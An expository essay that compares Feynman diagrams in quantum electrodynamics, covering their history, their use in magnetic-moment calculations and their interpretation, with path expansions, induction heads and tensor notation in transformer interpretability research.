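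Each extra photon adds two vertices and therefore a factor of e², which is about 1/137 in suitable units. There are nine ways to exchange two photons, and their terms contain e⁴ instead of e². The first few kinds of diagram therefore give a good approximation.

The drawing also leaves out some cases that the formula covers. It shows one electron emitting the photon and the other absorbing it, but the events could happen in a different order. In *Richard Feynman's Diagrams*, an interview with Frankel (2003), Kaiser says that Feynman and others had to explain such symmetries in words.

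### The electron's magnetic moment

One of the most precise tests of QED measures the electron's magnetic moment, which is how strongly a spinning electron responds to a magnetic field. In suitable units, the moment would be exactly 1 without virtual photons, which raise it slightly. Physicists write this correction as a series in powers of α/π (about 0.0023), where α is the same 1/137 as before.

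| Virtual photons | Diagrams | Size of the factor (α/π)ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 7 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 72 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 891 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 5 | 12,672 | 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The table counts only diagrams that stay connected after losing any single internal line, a condition stated in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences. *Tenth-Order Electron Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2014) gives the last two counts. From one row to the next, the number of diagrams grows by a factor of 7 to 14, while the factor in the last column becomes about 430 times smaller. However, the growth factor for the diagrams rises at each step. Weingarten (2025), in *Understanding Particle Interactions with Feynman Diagrams*, notes that such series typically diverge even after renormalization, so physicists have to stop after a finite number of terms.

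Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll first calculated the contribution of the seven diagrams in 1949 and got a magnetic moment of 1.001147. Eight years later, other physicists found several algebraic errors, which affected only the fifth decimal place. The diagrams made it easier to list all the terms, but people could still miscalculate them.

Having a separate diagram for each term helps researchers find the source of a disagreement between calculations. Two groups recently disagreed about the contribution of the 6,354 five-photon diagrams that contain no closed electron loops. One got 7.604 ± 0.140 and the other 6.824 ± 0.089, a difference of almost five standard errors. Aoyama, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of the tenth-Order QED contribution to the anomalous magnetic moment*, sorted the diagrams into 389 parts and compared the two calculations part by part. No single part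 differed significantly, but in 98 parts with a common structure, the small differences tended to be in the same direction, and together they explained the gap. This comparison, unlike the totals alone, showed which integrals to repeat. Aoyama's group recalculated those 98 parts with many more random samples and got a new total of 6.800 ± 0.128, which agrees with the other group's.

Physicists can also test the total without diagrams. *is QED finite?* (Cvitanović, 2025) lists a result by Kitano for the same contribution, 6.98 ± 0.94, calculated on a grid of points in space and time. It agrees with the diagram total but is much less precise. Experiments test the theory as a whole. According to *From Euler's play with infinite series to the anomalous magnetic moment* (2018), a 2008 measurement of the magnetic moment differed from a 2012 calculation by about one part in a trillion, not much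 more than the uncertainty.

### Learning to use the diagrams

Feynman's first presentation of his diagrams went badly. Niels Bohr, Paul Dirac and Edward Teller kept interrupting, and others asked what rules the diagrams followed. Freeman Dyson, who had spent much of 1948 talking to Feynman and Julian Schwinger, supplied the rules. He explained step by step how to draw the diagrams and translate them into formulas, and how to remove the infinities from any QED calculation. He also proved that Feynman's method was mathematically equivalent to Schwinger's, which used no diagrams, and to a third by Tomonaga Sin-itiro.

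Larkin and Simon would call Feynman's and Schwinger's methods informationally but not computationally equivalent. Dyson later said that Feynman, Schwinger and Tomonaga had kept the physical basis of the theory and "only changed the mathematical superstructure". *Feynman's Struggle and Dyson's Surprise*, a historical study, quotes this remark and uses Feynman's manuscripts to re-examine the view behind it.

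The published rules for Feynman diagrams were not enough to teach physicists the method. In the winter of 1950, a graduate student and two postdoctoral researchers exchanged letters to work out why they kept getting different answers to what should have been the same calculation. Dyson taught the method in person to other young researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Weiss reports in *Science News* that they had to meet secretly at first because the director, Robert Oppenheimer, disapproved.

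These researchers took jobs elsewhere and taught their own students. Kaiser found that they and the people they trained submitted more than four fifths of the articles using the diagrams in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, between 1949 and 1954. Soviet physicists hardly used the diagrams until they could meet American colleagues again in the mid-1950s, although the instructions had been in print for years. This supports Larkin and Simon's point that people have to learn how to use a diagram.

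Fewer than a fifth of the articles used the diagrams for the kind of QED calculation that Dyson had justified. More than half applied them to nuclear particles, which interact much more strongly. Estimates of the number that replaces 1/137 ranged from 7 to 57. If it is 10, each further exchange makes a term ten times larger, so the terms that physicists leave out matter more than those they keep. In 1951 Feynman warned Enrico Fermi not to believe any calculation in meson theory that used a Feynman diagram.

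Physicists kept drawing Feynman diagrams even when they had no reliable way to calculate nuclear forces term by term. Some used the diagrams as pictures of collisions, to classify the new particles that accelerators were producing. Geoffrey Chew's group in Berkeley tried to build a new theory on the diagrams to replace the one they came from. A reliable way to calculate the forces came only in 1973, when three physicists discovered that the force between quarks weakens at very short distances. Crease concludes from Kaiser's work that theorists' tools can remain in use after the theories they were meant for are abandoned. This also means that a notation's popularity is weak evidence that its users are right to rely on it.

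### Whether a diagram depicts a process

Physicists have disagreed from the start about what the diagrams mean. Kaiser told Frankel that Feynman thought they showed what really happens to the particles, whereas Dyson emphasised their use in calculation.

Most philosophers of physics hold that a single diagram represents only a mathematical term, for reasons Weingarten summarises. The lines can't be the paths of particles, because the uncertainty principle rules out an exact position and momentum at the same time. Virtual particles don't obey the usual relation between energy and momentum, so it is doubtful that they exist. And a prediction depends on the sum of many diagrams, so no single one describes what happened.

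Weingarten accepts these points about calculations but argues that physicists also use the diagrams without calculating anything. They teach the diagrams separately from the calculations, and in articles they refer to one or two diagrams to explain a process. For example, an electron and a positron can annihilate and produce a muon and an antimuon. The simplest diagram shows the first pair turning into a virtual photon, which turns into the second pair. Weingarten treats a small set of such diagrams as an idealized model, like others in science that nobody takes literally. Physicists can use it to understand which kinds of behaviour are possible.

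The work of Aoyama and colleagues gives a concrete reason to agree with the philosophers about calculations. For one of the 389 parts, their group's value was −0.161, while the other group's was 0.581. The groups had subtracted the infinities in different ways, and neither had made a mistake. Aoyama and colleagues had to work out how far apart the values should be before they could compare them. A diagram's number therefore depends partly on a convention, though the final total doesn't. This is not an objection to Weingarten's models, which don't assign a number to each diagram.

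### A transformer as a sum of paths

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues studied small transformers with attention heads but no MLPs. They also left out layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it.

Let E be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and U the matrix that turns the final vectors into scores for the next token. Because every head adds its output to the residual stream, a layer of 12 heads multiplies the stream by 1 + H₁ + … + H₁₂, where the 1 stands for the part that passes through unchanged. For a model with one layer,

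scores = U(1 + H₁ + … + H₁₂)E = UE + UH₁E + … + UH₁₂E

The first version has one factor for each layer. The second has one term for each path from input to output. With two layers of 12 heads there are two such brackets to multiply out:

- 1 direct path goes through no heads.
- 24 paths go through one head, which can be any of the 12 in either layer.
- 144 paths go through two heads, one of 12 in the first layer and one of 12 in the second.

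The total is 169, or 13 × 13. The expansion is exact as long as the attention scores are frozen. Attribution graphs also freeze the attention scores, and they are in effect an approximate successor to this method for models with MLPs.

The terms also don't depend on the axes of the residual stream. If someone rotates the stream by a matrix R, then E becomes RE, each head H becomes RHR⁻¹ and U becomes UR⁻¹, so the rotations cancel in every path. Researchers who study paths therefore don't have to decide which directions in the stream are meaningful, which is the problem that dictionaries are supposed to solve.

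Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that Dong and colleagues had already derived the same sum of paths for a different purpose, which was to study what attention networks can compute.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues also split each head into two parts. The query-key (QK) circuit determines which tokens the head attends to by setting the attention scores. The output-value (OV) circuit determines how attending to an earlier token affects the scores for the next token.

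In a one-layer model, researchers can multiply the weights together to get tables whose rows and columns are tokens. The direct path can use only the current token, for example to predict "Obama" after "Barack". A path through a head involves three tokens: an earlier one, the current one and the predicted one. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", a head can raise the score of "mind".

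The split also explains a kind of mistake. Suppose one head makes the model more likely to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at". What it copies depends only on "keep", so it makes "mind" and "bay" more likely in both cases, and therefore also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers often found such errors in their models. The equations show that a single head can't avoid these errors, which someone who saw only the model's output might have blamed on poor training.

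An exact description can still be too big to read. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each OV table has 2.5 billion entries, and the researchers mostly looked at the largest ones. In one model, they judged that 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied, making the tokens they attended to more likely to appear next.

### Induction heads

Two-layer models can copy more cleverly. Suppose a text contains "the cat sat" and later "the cat" again. An induction head helps the model to predict "sat":

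1. A head in the first layer looks one token back from every position and copies what it finds. At "sat", the residual stream now contains the information that the previous token was "cat".
2. At the second "cat", a head in the second layer looks for positions where the previous token was "cat", and finds "sat".
3. This second head, the induction head, copies "sat" and so raises its score as the next token.

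A one-layer model can't do this because the position of "sat" doesn't yet contain any information about the token before it when the heads compute their attention scores.

The main path for this prediction runs from "sat" through the induction head to the output, without passing through the first-layer head. The first-layer head instead changes where the induction head attends, which the sum of 169 paths treats as fixed. Elhage and colleagues therefore expanded the attention scores as well. A score multiplies information from the current position by information from an earlier one. In the second layer, each of these two factors is a sum of 13 parts (the token itself and the outputs of 12 first-layer heads), so the score also has 169 terms. For the induction heads, the important term combined the current token with the output of the head that attends to the previous token.

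The 144 paths through two heads reduced the model's loss only slightly. To measure this, the researchers ran the model with its attention scores fixed and removed every head's output from the stream, leaving only the direct path. They saved what each head would have added and inserted it in the next run, which brought in the paths through one head. Another round added the paths through two. Most of the heads' contribution came from single heads in the second layer.

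Elhage and colleagues also tested the induction heads on a random sequence of tokens, repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help with such a text, but the heads still found the right tokens. The researchers also checked whether the weights match a token with itself in step 2 and copy it in step 3, as the explanation requires. The weights of every induction head did both, by a measure the researchers admit is imperfect.

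The researchers later found a bug in their software that had hidden some connections between heads. Two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The main mechanism was still there, but it was more complicated than the original diagram suggested.

The path expansion was only partly responsible for the finding, since Elhage and colleagues say that readers may guess what induction heads do just by looking at which tokens they attend to. But attention patterns show each head separately, without connecting a head that looks one token back to a head that continues repeated phrases. The researchers found that connection by expanding the attention scores. They also report finding many induction heads in large models, built on the same principle.

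### A notation borrowed from physics

*Graphical tensor notation for interpretability*, a post partly adapted from a physics thesis, applies directly to transformers a physics notation that Roger Penrose introduced in 1971. The notation represents an array of numbers as a shape with one "leg" for each index, so a vector has one leg and a matrix has two. Joining two legs means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Two joined vectors have no free legs, so the result is a single number. A matrix joined to a vector has one free leg, so the result is a vector. The drawing makes it obvious what kind of array the result is, whereas a reader of a written formula with ten arrays has to match up the index letters to work this out.

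In a diagram of a transformer, the residual stream has one leg for the position in the text and another for the vector at that position. With attention frozen, only the attention pattern connects to the position leg, so a reader can see that no other part moves information between tokens. The post expands a two-layer transformer into ten terms before separating the individual heads, because it counts the ways the first layer can change which positions the second layer attends to as well as what the second layer copies from them.

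The notation was designed for linear operations, which are all that quantum mechanics needs. The post has to add "bubbles" for nonlinear functions, and a reader must calculate everything inside a bubble before applying the function. The post also uses the notation to build an induction head by hand, and its attention pattern on a repeated sequence of random vectors looks like that of a real induction head. This confirms that the mechanism is sufficient, but Elhage and colleagues had already described it. The drawings make a known result easier to follow, but the post doesn't report any discovery that researchers first made with them.

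### Long paths and nonlinear layers

The same post calls the path expansion "reminiscent of a perturbation theory", the physicists' term for calculations like those in QED. Kaiser and Weingarten write only about physics, and Elhage and colleagues derive their expansion from the transformer's equations. None of these sources makes the more detailed comparison with Feynman diagrams that follows.

In both notations, a fixed rule translates each drawing into a term. Two people who draw the same path through the same transformer will calculate the same contribution, and neither needs to label anything first. This is an advantage over graphs of latents, whose interpretation depends heavily on how researchers label and group the nodes.

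Physicists can estimate the size of a QED term by counting its vertices, but a transformer has no small constant like 1/137 that would let researchers estimate the size of a path by counting its heads. An attention-only model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 13¹² paths, or about 23 trillion, and more than three quarters of them go through 11 or 12 heads. Even if every head weakened a signal by a factor of 137, the 144 paths through exactly one head could together outweigh the direct path if their contributions all pointed in the same direction.

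The post's author therefore thinks the expansion is useful only if a few terms account for most of the model's output. This may be true of GPT-2, where each head reads and writes only 64 dimensions of a 768-dimensional stream, so many heads may hardly affect one another. But this has to be checked for each model, and Elhage and colleagues suspect that paths through several heads matter more in larger ones. A researcher who ignores long paths without checking risks dropping large terms, as physicists did when they used diagrams for nuclear forces.

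The transformer's sum is finite, which gives it one advantage over the physicists' series. When the attention patterns are held fixed and the model has no MLPs, the paths add up to exactly the model's output, so researchers can measure the error from leaving some out.

With MLPs, a transformer's output is no longer an exact sum of separate path contributions, because the activation function is nonlinear. Suppose a neuron receives 3 along one path and −2 along another. ReLU applied to the total, 1, gives 1. Applied to each path separately, it gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Physicists can expand their nonlinear equations because the interaction is weak, so they can expand in powers of its strength. An activation function has no such small quantity.

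This limit is serious because MLPs contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. In 2023, Chris Olah, one of the researchers, called it the paper's biggest weakness. *The Residual Expansion*, a post proposing an extension, also objects that the framework is tied to heads and the residual stream and leaves out superposition and SAEs.

Researchers studying transformers are better placed than physicists to find out whether a single term matters. Elhage and colleagues could remove whole groups of paths and see how the loss changed, whereas nobody can switch off one Feynman diagram in nature and measure what is left. Their test of the 144 two-head paths kept the attention scores fixed, so it left intact the link between layers that induction heads depend on. The test therefore doesn't show that the two layers barely work together, although its result could easily be read that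 way.
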